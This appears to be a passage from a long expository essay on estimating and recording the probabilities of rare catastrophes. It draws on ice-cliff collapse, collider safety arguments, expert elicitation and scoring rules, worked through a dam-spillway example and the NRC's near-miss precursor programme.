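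The critical height of an ice cliff depends on the condition of the ice. *Modeling ice cliff stability using a new Mohr-Coulomb-based phase field fracture model* (2025) cites one calculation for cliffs that end on land, which gives a maximum height of 220 metres for intact ice and 100 metres for ice with crevasses.

Robert DeConto and David Pollard made marine ice-cliff instability prominent in 2016 by building a simple version of it into a model of the whole Antarctic ice sheet. Crawford, Benn and colleagues (2021) note in *Marine ice-cliff instability modeling* that such projections can exceed a metre of sea-level rise by 2100 at current emission rates. The gap between models widens with time. According to *The Ronne Ice Shelf survived the last interglacial*, most models predict a few tens of centimetres of sea-level rise from Antarctica by 2200 under very high emissions, but the one that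 includes ice-cliff instability, which also assumes strong ocean warming, predicts five metres.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had to decide what to do with such results in its sixth assessment report, published from 2021. It left the mechanism out of its main "likely" ranges, because they exclude ice-sheet processes that scientists can't yet quantify with confidence, and showed a separate high-end case. ICCI's *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report*, a summary by a network of ice scientists and policy experts, gives the figures for very high emissions:

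| | Sea-level rise |
|---|---|
| Likely range for 2100 | 0.63–1.01 metres |
| High-end case for 2100 | 2 metres |
| High-end case for 2150 | 5 metres |

The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Chapter09*, its chapter on oceans, ice and sea level, devotes a box to this "high-end storyline". *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* explains that the Panel wanted regional planners to keep both kinds of uncertainty when they adapted the projections. The box was a good solution because it shows readers the two metres without changing the main range to reflect a contested mechanism. However, a planner may copy only the likely range, which treats the high-end case as impossible. Even without collapsing cliffs, sea level could rise above that range, because the IPCC's "likely" leaves up to a one in three chance of an outcome outside it.

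The evidence for ice-cliff instability comes mainly from the distant past. *Climate model differences contribute deep uncertainty in future Antarctic ice loss* cites high sea levels in earlier warm periods, which some scientists can explain only with this mechanism, and seabed marks left by the keels of deep icebergs as the last ice age ended. It also notes that other processes can explain the high sea levels, and that slow loss of the shelves or a jam of floating ice could hold the cliffs back. The 2025 finding that the Ronne Ice Shelf survived the last warm period, more than 115,000 years ago, further weakens the evidence from the past. Possible ice loss in that period partly motivated the settings in the model that reaches five metres.

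Newer models have also made a runaway collapse look less likely. In *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability*, Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) removed the floating ice from three models of the region around Thwaites Glacier, which holds enough ice to raise sea levels by 65 centimetres. In all three, Thwaites did not retreat further this century. In *The potential of Marine Ice Cliff Instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited*, Sun and Gudmundsson (2026) tested DeConto and Pollard's rule in a more detailed model. Tall cliffs retreated at first, but the ice behind them soon stretched and thinned, which lowered the cliffs and reversed the retreat. The rule also predicted retreat in slow-moving areas where cliffs already stand more than 80 metres high but no one has observed retreat.

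These results don't rule out the mechanism. *Something Unexpected Is Happening to Antarctica's Collapsing Ice Cliffs* (SciTechDaily, 2026), an article from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports satellite observations of cliffs that collapsed unexpectedly fast and then stabilised. Another test may come soon, as Robert Larter of the British Antarctic Survey told Live Science in May that the last ice shelf in front of Thwaites would very probably break up in 2026 (*Poised to disintegrate*, 2026). The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration doesn't expect this to cause a sudden, large acceleration of the glacier, because the shelf already does little to hold it back (*Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier and sea-level rise*, 2025).

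This evidence supports the IPCC's decision to show ice-cliff instability but keep it outside the main range. Dropping the two-metre case along with the mechanism would be a mistake, though. The Collaboration, a British and American research programme, says that a general collapse of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet in this century or the next can't be ruled out even without runaway cliff collapse. It also identified previously unrecognised processes, such as tides that pump warm seawater up to 10 kilometres under the glacier. A modeler would do better to name the branch after the outcome, "rapid loss of Antarctic ice", so that it stays in the model if one mechanism is ruled out.

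### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Three models that agree about Thwaites could still share a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this possibility matters most when an analysis reports a tiny probability. The report gives only the probability of a catastrophe X on the assumption that its argument is sound. If A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

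P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if so, a one in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. Then

P(X) = 1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999 + 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/1,000,000

The result is a thousand times the report's figure, almost entirely because of the chance of a flaw. The same allowance would raise the blocked spillway's rate only from 2 to 2.1 failures per 100,000 years, so an engineer can ignore the allowance for ordinary risks.

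A one in 1,000 chance that a scientific argument is flawed isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw can be in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

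The main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One analysis put the chance that a collider at Brookhaven in New York would produce a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion a year. If each of the analysis's 30 or so steps had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far higher than the estimated risk. After the collider had run for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case. The safety case had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but people can only observe a planet that has survived.

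However, the corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion a year, even lower than the original limit, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues answer that when a report's figure is already close to zero, almost any other figure would be higher, so doubt raises the estimate on average. This is correct, but the size of the increase depends on P(X given not A), and they concede that we have very little idea what that probability is for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. If the reader in the example changed that input from one in 1,000 to one in a million, the answer would fall from one in a million to about two in a billion.

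The possibility that an argument is flawed is a good reason to distrust a very small probability, but a poor basis for choosing another. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a safety analysis of the CERN collider, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would produce a disastrous black hole. No single argument is reliable enough to support that as an overall estimate. The same problem arises when a modeller screens out a scenario by showing that its frequency falls below a very low cut-off.

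Independent arguments help much more than a more precise estimate. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and share no assumptions, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Mangano and Steven Giddings used three arguments. First, black holes should evaporate at once. Second, if they don't, they should keep their electric charge, so those produced by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and other bodies without doing harm. Third, if both of those arguments fail, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The arguments aren't fully independent, because all three use current physics, but the second and third each cover a case that the previous one would miss.

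### Conditions for getting in

An obvious objection is that no one can rule anything out completely. Philosophers call an extreme version Pascal's mugging, in which someone claims a harm so large that even a tiny probability of it outweighs every other concern. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That may answer the objection for AI, but it isn't a general rule, because anyone can claim a high probability.

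Ord and colleagues consider the fear that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. With no plausible mechanism, they argue, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two fears cancel out. A scenario without a stated mechanism therefore gives no reason to choose one action over another, which is a reason to require one. But mechanisms are easy to invent, and people tend to overestimate the probability of a detailed story. A useful mechanism includes something measurable, such as the height at which an ice cliff fails.

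A partial precedent is hard to invent. The landslide at the dam has a precedent in Vajont, and a coronavirus pandemic had precedents in SARS and MERS. But requiring a precedent would rule out any disaster caused by a new technology until after it had happened, so it is fairer to look for precedents for the separate steps. Precedents can also mislead people about scale. SARS showed that a new coronavirus could kill hundreds of people around the world, and British officials treated that as the worst a new coronavirus could do.

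The third possible condition is that serious attempts to rule the scenario out have failed. This is the most demanding condition, and it encourages research. Its weakness is that a scenario can fail to meet it simply because nobody has tried to rule that scenario out.

| Scenario | Mechanism | Partial precedent | Attempts to rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus pandemic, as seen in 2019 | Yes | SARS and MERS | None that succeeded |
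| Runaway ice-cliff collapse | Yes | High seas in past warm periods, disputed | Partly successful for Thwaites this century |
| Black hole at a collider | Yes, if current physics is wrong | None | Three arguments against it |
| Dropped pencil | No | No | Unnecessary |

A sensible rule is to require a mechanism in every case, plus either a partial precedent or a serious but failed attempt to rule the scenario out. The pandemic easily meets this standard. Ice-cliff collapse still meets it, though less clearly than in 2016, and the black hole doesn't. A scenario with an unexamined mechanism could get a provisional place while someone examines it.

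A scenario that meets the conditions gets its own line, but it still has no credible probability to add to the total. The engineer can leave the dam's total at 100 and write beneath it that a landslide could also destroy the dam, that the geologists' guesses range from 0.1 to 100 failures per 100,000 years, and that the sensors are worth buying if the true rate is above 2.

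## Recording a probability so that it can be checked

A later engineer could learn more from the note about the landslide than from the figure of 2 for the blocked spillway. The spillway entry doesn't include who estimated the figure, what they assumed about the gate or what might show the figure to be wrong.

### What an entry needs

First, the event must be defined so that two people would agree on whether it had happened. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, advises that questions specify the time, place, units and method of investigation. Even careful wording can fail. In a test on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, two of the 14 questions turned out to be ambiguous, and a third never got an answer because the method of counting stranded turtles changed during the study.

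The entry should also specify what kind of "best estimate" it gives. For the dam's gate, the median failure probability is 1% and the mean is about 2.6%, and an expert who offers a "best guess" could intend either. A date matters because people change their minds, as the forecasters in the conditional-trees study did within months. This is a full entry for the blocked spillway:

| Field | Entry |
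|---|---|
| Event | Debris blocks the spillway, the backup gate fails to release the water, and the dam fails. Floods too large for a clear spillway count under "floods over the top". If an earthquake had already damaged the gate, the failure counts under "earthquakes". |
| Time span | Any one year from 2027 to 2031 |
| Conditions | The dam has one backup gate, and the owner doesn't repair or replace it. The gate's failure probability applies once debris has blocked the spillway. |
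| Best estimate | 2 failures per 100,000 years (median), from one blockage in 500 years and a 1% chance that the gate then fails. The mean is 5.3. |
| 90% range | 0.2 to 20, from a gate failure probability of 0.1% to 10%. This leaves out uncertainty about blockages. |
| Evidence and reasoning | Blockages: storm records, plus estimates of how often trees reach the spillway, lodge there and defeat the crew. Gate: it opened in 99% of routine tests, all in calm weather. |
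| Dependence | A storm that brings debris may also cut the gate's power. Large floods carry debris, so this scenario is more likely in the same years as "floods over the top". |
| Place in the model | Own branch. The scenario causes only 2% of failures, but the total would triple if the gate always failed, nobody has tested the gate in a storm, and a test could change the owner's decision about repairs. |
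| Author and date | J. Hart, dam safety engineer, 7 October 2026 |
| What would change it | A test that finds the gate worn would raise the estimate to about 20. A blockage before 2032, which has a 1% chance on these figures, would cast doubt on the rate of one in 500 years. |

The entry should state why the scenario has a central place in the model, because the probability alone doesn't justify that place. Someone who saw only the 2% might move the scenario back into "other" to simplify the model. If the reason were written down, they would first have to find out whether anyone had tested the gate.

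### Words instead of numbers

Many experts would rather write "unlikely" than "2 in 100,000". In 1951, U.S. intelligence analysts called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office responsible, later asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Both the IPCC and the U.S. intelligence community now define their terms:

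| Term | IPCC | U.S. intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

A 60% chance is "likely" on the American scale and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale. Neither scale suits a catastrophe model. The dam's 0.1% yearly chance of failure and the blocked spillway's 0.002% are both "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC scale, although the first is 50 times the second. Both are below the bottom of the American scale.

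Readers can misinterpret a term such as "likely" even when they can look up its definition. In 2009, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por published an experiment in which volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probability each one conveyed. The answers varied widely and were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even among those who could consult its definitions. A later study in 24 countries found the same tendency. Printing the numerical range next to each term brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

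Words avoid making a probability look more precise than the evidence behind it, but so does a wide numerical range, and someone can later compare the range with what happened. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction of a "significant" increase in damage is much harder to refute than one of a tenfold increase. An entry can include a word for readers who want one, as long as the number is beside it.

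### Estimates from a group

An engineer who estimates the gate's reliability alone may hold an unusual view without knowing it. The IDEA procedure ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") uses a group instead. Each expert researches the question and answers it privately. A facilitator then shows everyone the answers under code names, and the group discusses why they differ. Each expert answers again in private, and an analyst averages the second answers. The experts don't have to agree, because the discussion is meant only to clear up misreadings and share evidence.

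For a quantity, IDEA uses a four-step question. At the dam, it could be about how many times the gate would fail in 1,000 blockages:

1. What is the lowest plausible number?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number is between your lowest and highest?

The extremes come first so that people consider them before settling on a best guess. For a single event, such as a blockage before 2032, IDEA omits the fourth step because people would have to say how confident they are in a probability.

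Experts choose different confidence levels, so the analyst converts their ranges to a common level, usually 80% or 90%. If B is the best guess, L and U are the lowest and highest values, C is the expert's confidence and S is the common level, the new limits are

lower = B − (B − L) × S / C

upper = B + (U − B) × S / C

Suppose an engineer gives a lower limit of 2, an upper limit of 40 and a best estimate of 10, with 60% confidence in the range. To convert the range to 80% confidence, the formula stretches the differences between the best estimate and the limits. This gives an upper limit of 50 and a lower limit of −0.7, which the analyst has to raise to zero. Hemming and colleagues use this formula because it is simple and the experts can correct the result in the second round. It works badly for small probabilities, because a lower limit of zero implies that the gate might never fail. Stretching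 the ratios between the best estimate and the limits instead gives a more sensible range of about 1.2 to 63.

The Great Barrier Reef test gives some evidence that the procedure works. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, divided 76 people into eight groups and scored them on 13 questions. After the discussion, six of the eight groups had more accurate best estimates than three-quarters of the individuals. The median group's 80% ranges contained the truth for ten questions (77%), up from nine (69%) before the discussion. No control group answered twice without a discussion, so a second look alone might have produced the improvement.

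Reputation was a poor guide to accuracy, and neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted it. Participants nominated men as experts more than twice as often as women, but the median man's 80% ranges contained the true value only 61% of the time, compared with 81% for the median woman, whose ranges were slightly wider. The pooled estimates of all 58 people who finished were no better than those of an average group of five to nine.

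Averaging also lets one person distort the result. When one group estimated the density of coral-eating starfish on a reef, a single high answer raised the first average to 10.16 per survey tow, although everyone else's best guess was 0.5 or less. Three people revised their answers after the discussion, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. Marine scientists treat 0.22 as the start of an outbreak, so even the second average would have wrongly indicated one. Hemming and colleagues recommend publishing each expert's final answer along with the average, which would let readers see such an outlier.

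### Giving better experts more weight

Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by their performance on test questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them. In a U.S. study of food-borne illness, for example, experts had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. If these are right, then out of 20 true values about one should fall below the 5th percentile, nine between it and the median, nine between the median and the 95th percentile, and one above. The expert's calibration score, C, is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the actual one if the percentiles were right. The information score, I, is higher for narrower ranges. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables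 in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) gives the rule for combining them:

weight ∝ C × I if C is at least α, and zero otherwise

The analyst chooses the cut-off α that gives the combined forecast the best score. Suppose α is 0.05 and three experts have calibration scores of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.001 and information scores of 1, 2 and 3. The first gets two-thirds of the weight and the second gets one-third. The third gives the narrowest ranges but gets no weight, because the true values fall outside them too often.

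Poorly calibrated experts are common. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts and found that about three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05. When they calculated the experts' weights from 80% of the test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would win that many studies about once in five million tries.

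Cooke invented the method, though, and the measure of success was calibration multiplied by information. Performance weighting scored higher because it gave narrower ranges, but its average calibration score was slightly worse, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. That trade is less attractive in a catastrophe model, where a range that is too narrow can leave out the scenario that matters.

The same data suggest that combining the experts' whole distributions with equal weights gives much of the benefit without test questions. Averaging the experts' medians produced errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as equally weighted distributions did. The errors from equally weighted distributions were therefore only about 1.13 times as large as those from performance weighting.

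IDEA averages the ends of the experts' ranges, which is a problem when the experts disagree widely. Suppose one engineer puts the gate's failure probability between 0.1% and 0.3%, and another puts it between 8% and 12%. Averaging the ends gives a range of about 4% to 6%, which neither engineer believes. Combining their distributions keeps both possibilities. Cooke and colleagues call averaging the ends a "rather severe mistake". Hemming and colleagues accept that the evidence against it calls for more research, but they keep it for now because it is quick and easy to explain.

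The classical model is also "fairly demanding", as Hanea and Nane write in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. The analyst has to find good test questions, and for rare disasters these can only be about more ordinary quantities. Questions about gates in routine use can identify engineers who give honest ranges, but the answers can't show that those engineers are good at judging a storm nobody has seen.

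Language models can be tested in the same way. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used Cooke's weights to combine answers from several models. The method gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though it wasn't the best on every measure. It helped most when some of the models were unreliable.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

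Once an event has happened or failed to happen, a scoring rule can measure how good the forecast was. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, compare the two most common ones. If f is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome,

Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)²

logarithmic score = ln(f)

A perfect forecast has a Brier score and a logarithmic score of zero. The worst Brier score is 2, and the worst logarithmic score is minus infinity. Both scoring rules are "proper", so forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe.

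Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 0.1% chance and another gives it 1%:

| | Forecast of 0.1% | Forecast of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if it doesn't happen | 0.000002 | 0.0002 |
| Brier score if it happens | 1.996 | 1.960 |
| Logarithmic score if it doesn't happen | −0.001 | −0.010 |
| Logarithmic score if it happens | −6.9 | −4.6 |

If the disaster doesn't happen, the two forecasters get almost the same score under both the Brier and logarithmic rules. If it does, their Brier scores differ by less than 2%, although one forecast was ten times the other. Their logarithmic scores differ much more, which is why Karger and colleagues prefer the logarithmic rule for low probabilities.

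But no scoring rule can make up for a lack of events. If the true chance is 1%, the forecaster who said 0.1% has a 99% chance of outscoring the one who said 1% on a single question. Over 100 independent questions of the same kind, there is a 37% chance that no disaster happens and the worse forecaster wins. Even over 500 questions, that forecaster has about a 4% chance of winning under the logarithmic rule.

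The logarithmic rule also gives a forecaster a score of minus infinity if an event they called impossible happens, and no later success can make up for that. A model that leaves out a scenario and has no residual category runs the same risk.

Some researchers want a rule that penalizes underestimates of a catastrophe more than overestimates, because underestimates do more harm. Karger and colleagues disagree, since such a rule would give forecasters a reason to exaggerate. They would keep the forecasts unbiased and let policymakers decide how cautious to be. This is better for a catastrophe model too, because if an engineer inflates the gate's failure probability for safety, the owner can't tell how much of the figure comes from evidence and how much from caution.

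### Nearer events to score

Forecasters can be scored much sooner on events that are more common than the catastrophe and connected to it. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether the gate fails 1% or 10% of the time in storms, and the owner plans ten storm tests. The first engineer should put the probability of at least one failure at about 10%, and the second at about 65%. If the gate fails at least once, their Brier scores are about 1.64 and 0.24. If it never fails, they are about 0.02 and 0.85. Ten tests don't settle which engineer is right, but they provide much better evidence than years of waiting for the dam to fail.

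Records from other dams can help check the blockage rate. If 100 similar dams each have a blockage once in 500 years on average, their owners should see about two in a decade. Ten blockages would show that the rate was too low. No blockages would be only weak evidence that it was too high, because there is a 14% chance of seeing none even if the rate is correct.

A good score on such indicators shows that someone understands gates or debris, but not that they are right about the remaining steps, such as whether the dam would survive if the gate stayed shut. The problem is worse for catastrophes without a well-understood chain of events. Karger and colleagues suggest choosing several early indicators that are each closely related to the long-term outcome but not to one another. They admit there is no objective way to confirm that experts have picked the right ones.

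The engineer can find some mistakes without waiting for an event. The chance of a failure within ten years can't be lower than the chance within one, and for the blocked spillway it should be about 20 in 100,000. The engineer can ask one group about one year and a similar group about ten. If both groups give about the same answer, they probably paid little attention to the time span. Consistent answers may still both be wrong.

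### Predicting other people's forecasts

Karger and colleagues also propose reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody can answer for decades. They would randomly divide forecasters with good records into two teams and ask each team to predict the median of the other's forecasts. Scores would be available within days. If the teams can't communicate and each expects the other to be careful, a team's best strategy is to work out the most accurate answer it can, because that is what the other team should be doing. The method fails if the teams collude or settle on an obvious number such as 50%.

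The evidence so far comes from the method's developers. They report that, in an experiment published in 2021 that used questions whose answers could be checked, forecasters who predicted one another's forecasts were often as accurate as those who predicted the events themselves. Karger and colleagues expect the method to hold up better than ordinary forecasting over long periods, but they say nobody yet knows how quickly its accuracy would fade.

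Reciprocal scoring can discourage careless answers and show where two teams see a problem differently, but it can't reveal a mistake that both teams share. Suppose both teams at the dam read the same reports of calm-weather tests, put the gate's failure probability at 1% and correctly predict each other's answer. Both get a perfect score, even if the gate fails 10% of the time in storms. The engineer could reduce this risk by giving the teams different evidence, such as the test reports to one and the repair records of similar gates to the other, and by noting in the entry what each team saw.

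## Revising estimates and deciding when to review them

The entry for the blocked spillway lists findings that would change its estimate. Suppose the owner pays for 20 tests of the backup gate in storms, and the gate fails once. The tests alone suggest a failure rate of 5%, five times the engineer's 1%. The revised estimate should take into account both the test results and what the engineer knew before them.

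### Updating the gate's failure rate

Bayes' theorem combines the two. The calculation is easiest if the engineer describes the gate's failure probability with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which works as if the engineer had already seen a failures and b successes. Beta(0.5, 49.5) carries the weight of 50 earlier tests with half a failure among them, so its mean is 0.5/50, or 1%. It leaves the engineer 95% sure that the true figure is below about 4%, which is more confident than the wide range used for the sensitivity analysis. After new tests,

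mean = (a + failures) / (a + b + tests)

| Result of the tests | New distribution | Gate's failure probability | Failures from a blocked spillway, per 100,000 years | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Beta(0.5, 49.5) | 1.0% | 2.0 | 2.0% |
| One failure in 20 | Beta(1.5, 68.5) | 2.1% | 4.3 | 4.2% |
| No failures in 20 | Beta(0.5, 69.5) | 0.7% | 1.4 | 1.4% |
| No failures in 200 | Beta(0.5, 249.5) | 0.2% | 0.4 | 0.4% |

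One failure doubles the scenario's share, and it takes a long run of successes to make the scenario negligible.

The size of the change depends on how much weight the engineer gave to the original 1%. With Beta(5, 495), which has the same mean but the weight of 500 earlier tests, one failure in 20 would raise the estimate only to 1.2%. With the weight of five tests, the same result would raise it to 4.2%. The engineer should choose the weight before seeing the results, because someone who chooses it afterwards can make almost any result look unimportant.

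The formula also assumes that the tests resemble the event in the model. If the 200 clean tests all took place in calm weather, they are weak evidence of how the gate would perform in a storm. The engineer might count each one as a tenth of a storm test, which would lower the estimate to 0.7% instead of 0.2%. That fraction is a judgement, but it is easier to dispute than an unstated assumption that the gate works equally well in calm weather and storms. Two hundred tests in one afternoon on a freshly greased gate should also count for less than 200 spread over ten years.

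Estimates can also be revised using evidence other than counts. Suppose again that the gate has a 10% chance of being worn, in which case its failure rate is 10%, and is otherwise sound. An inspector then finds a kind of rust that is three times as common on worn gates as on sound ones. The odds that the gate is worn rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or a 25% chance, and the gate's average failure probability rises from 1% to 2.5%.

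### Separate limits for promotion and demotion

If a single limit decides whether a scenario has its own branch, chance alone can repeatedly remove and restore that branch. Suppose the limit is 1.5% of the total. The blocked spillway starts at 2%, so it has a branch. After 20 clean tests, its share falls to 1.4% and it loses the branch. A failure on the next test raises the share to 4.1% and restores the branch. Another 140 clean tests lower the share to 1.4% again, and one more failure raises it to 2.4%. The branch has now been removed twice and restored twice, although a gate with a constant 1% failure rate would produce about two failures in 162 tests.

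Each change costs money and makes this year's model harder to compare with last year's. It also gives people another chance to misjudge the scenario, because naming a scenario tends to raise the probability they assign to it.

The remedy is to set a lower limit for demotion than for promotion. If the blocked spillway gains a branch at 1.5% and loses it only below 0.5%, it keeps the branch throughout those 162 tests. Starting from the original estimate, the share would fall below 0.5% only after 154 clean tests in a row, which would be good evidence that the gate is reliable.

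The drawback is that a scenario's place now depends on its history. A blocked spillway might cause 1% of failures at each of two dams but have a branch in only one model, because its share there used to be 2%. This makes the dams harder to compare, but it doesn't affect either model's total as long as the residual category includes every scenario without a branch.

A small share alone shouldn't be enough to demote a scenario. After 200 clean tests, the total would still triple if the gate were certain to fail, which was one of the reasons for giving the scenario a branch. The engineer should check every reason in the record and demote the scenario only if none still applies. The engineer then moves its 0.4 failures back into "other", which rises from 8 to 8.4, and keeps on file the findings that would justify another look.

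### Scoring near misses

Nuclear regulators can't deliberately melt a reactor's core to test it, so they study events that could have led to a meltdown but didn't. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyse such events with the methods of the Reactor Safety Study. The NRC set up a programme to do so after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the programme works.

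Analysts put each event into a computer model of the plant and calculate one of two scores. If equipment was broken or out of service but nothing else went wrong, the score is the increase in the probability of core damage over the period when it was unavailable. If something else did go wrong, such as a loss of outside power, the score is the probability that core damage would follow from an event of that kind. When both apply, analysts use the higher score.

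Both scores are easy to calculate for the dam. Suppose an inspector discovers that the gate had been seized for three months. Debris blocks the spillway once in 500 years, and a working gate would have failed 1% of the time anyway, so the seized gate added

1/4 year × 1/500 per year × 0.99 ≈ 1 in 2,000

to the probability of a dam failure. That is half of the dam's normal risk for a whole year. If debris does block the spillway and the gate opens, the score is 1%, the chance that the gate would have failed.

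The nuclear programme generally calls an event a "precursor" if its score is at least one in a million. It calls the event "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000, and includes significant events in reports to Congress. On this scale, the seized gate would be important and the blockage significant.

The threshold can be higher for events that shut down a reactor. If the plant's own score for a lasting loss of its feedwater or its condenser, two normal means of removing heat, is above one in a million, that score becomes the threshold. This keeps routine shutdowns off the list, but it also means the list doesn't rank the year's events by risk. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), a transformer fire at the Waterford plant scored six in a million and didn't count, because the plant's threshold was 18 in a million, while a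 loss of outside power at South Texas counted with a score of four in a million.

Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. A first screening removed 141 of them, and analysts found nine precursors among the other 24. A tenth came from an inspection of a failed diesel generator for which the plant had filed no event report. A second analyst and a manager check every analysis, and the plant has 30 days to comment on each precursor.

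From 2015 to 2024 the programme found 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period. But two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so the number of precursors is a poor guide to risk. The most recent significant precursor on the 2024 list was at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002. Analysts assessed cracks and damage in the reactor vessel's lid together with possible faults in the emergency cooling. The NRC reports that in fiscal year 2025 no event at a commercial nuclear plant met the criteria for an "abnormal occurrence", a category that includes significant precursors.

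The programme can also show when a particular branch needs review. Sixteen precursors from 2022 to 2024 involved failures of emergency diesel generators, matching the record for any three-year period. The ten-year data show no statistically significant trend (p = 0.2), and NRC concludes that its oversight remains effective. That may be right for the industry as a whole, but a modeler with a separate branch for diesel failures should still check whether its failure rate is out of date, because a trend in rare events can take years to become statistically significant.

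A near miss is evidence about the model's inputs as well as an event to score. Suppose the engineer's estimated blockage rate has the same weight as a record of one blockage in 500 years, and debris then blocks the spillway within five years. The new rate is two in 505 years, almost double the old one. The gate opened, so its estimated failure probability falls slightly, to 0.98%. The estimate for the scenario still rises from 2 to 3.9 failures per 100,000 years, so an owner who considered only the gate's success would wrongly conclude that the risk had fallen.

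The scores depend on the accuracy of the plant models. Most of these models leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge separately whether those hazards would push an event over the threshold. The programme uses its findings to correct the models, and reviewers can also select an event they judge from experience to have been dangerous. But the programme covers only American plants, so it leaves out near misses such as the one in 2004, when the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded a pump house at India's Madras nuclear plant, which would have been useful to anyone with a reactor on a coast.

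### How good forecasters revise

Research on forecasting offers some evidence about how often people should revise an estimate, and by how much. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed a four-year tournament run for a U.S. intelligence research agency. In the main sample, 515 people forecast political and economic events around the world and could change their answers at any time before a question closed. Half of the 481 questions were open for less than 81 days.

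The researchers measured each person's updating habits on a random half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half, then repeated this with 50 different splits. They also divided the forecasters at the median into those who revised often or seldom, and in small or large steps. A Brier score of zero is perfect:

| Updating habit | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small, frequent revisions | 0.292 |
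| Large, frequent revisions | 0.374 |
| Small, infrequent revisions | 0.394 |
| Large, infrequent revisions | 0.432 |

It took few revisions to count as "frequent" here, since the average person made only two forecasts per question, including the first. The average revision was 20 percentage points. Superforecasters working in teams made about five forecasts per question and revised them by 11 points at a time.

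Deliberately making revisions smaller is unlikely to improve forecasts. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every revision shrunk by up to 30%, the final forecasts became up to 4% less accurate, while making the revisions 20–30% larger improved accuracy by 0.3%. People who made small revisions did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction. Those who revised often started no better than others but improved more over time.

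An hour of randomly assigned training made revisions 12% smaller on average, and the smaller revisions accounted for about 29% of the training's effect on accuracy. The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to combine several sources, which probably gave them better starting points, but it didn't recommend small revisions.

The results apply only partly to rare catastrophes, because revisions to tiny estimates are better measured as ratios than in percentage points. Raising the estimate for the blocked spillway from 2 to 20 failures per 100,000 years changes the annual probability by 0.018 percentage points, which would count as a very small step in the tournament, but it multiplies the scenario's estimated risk by ten.

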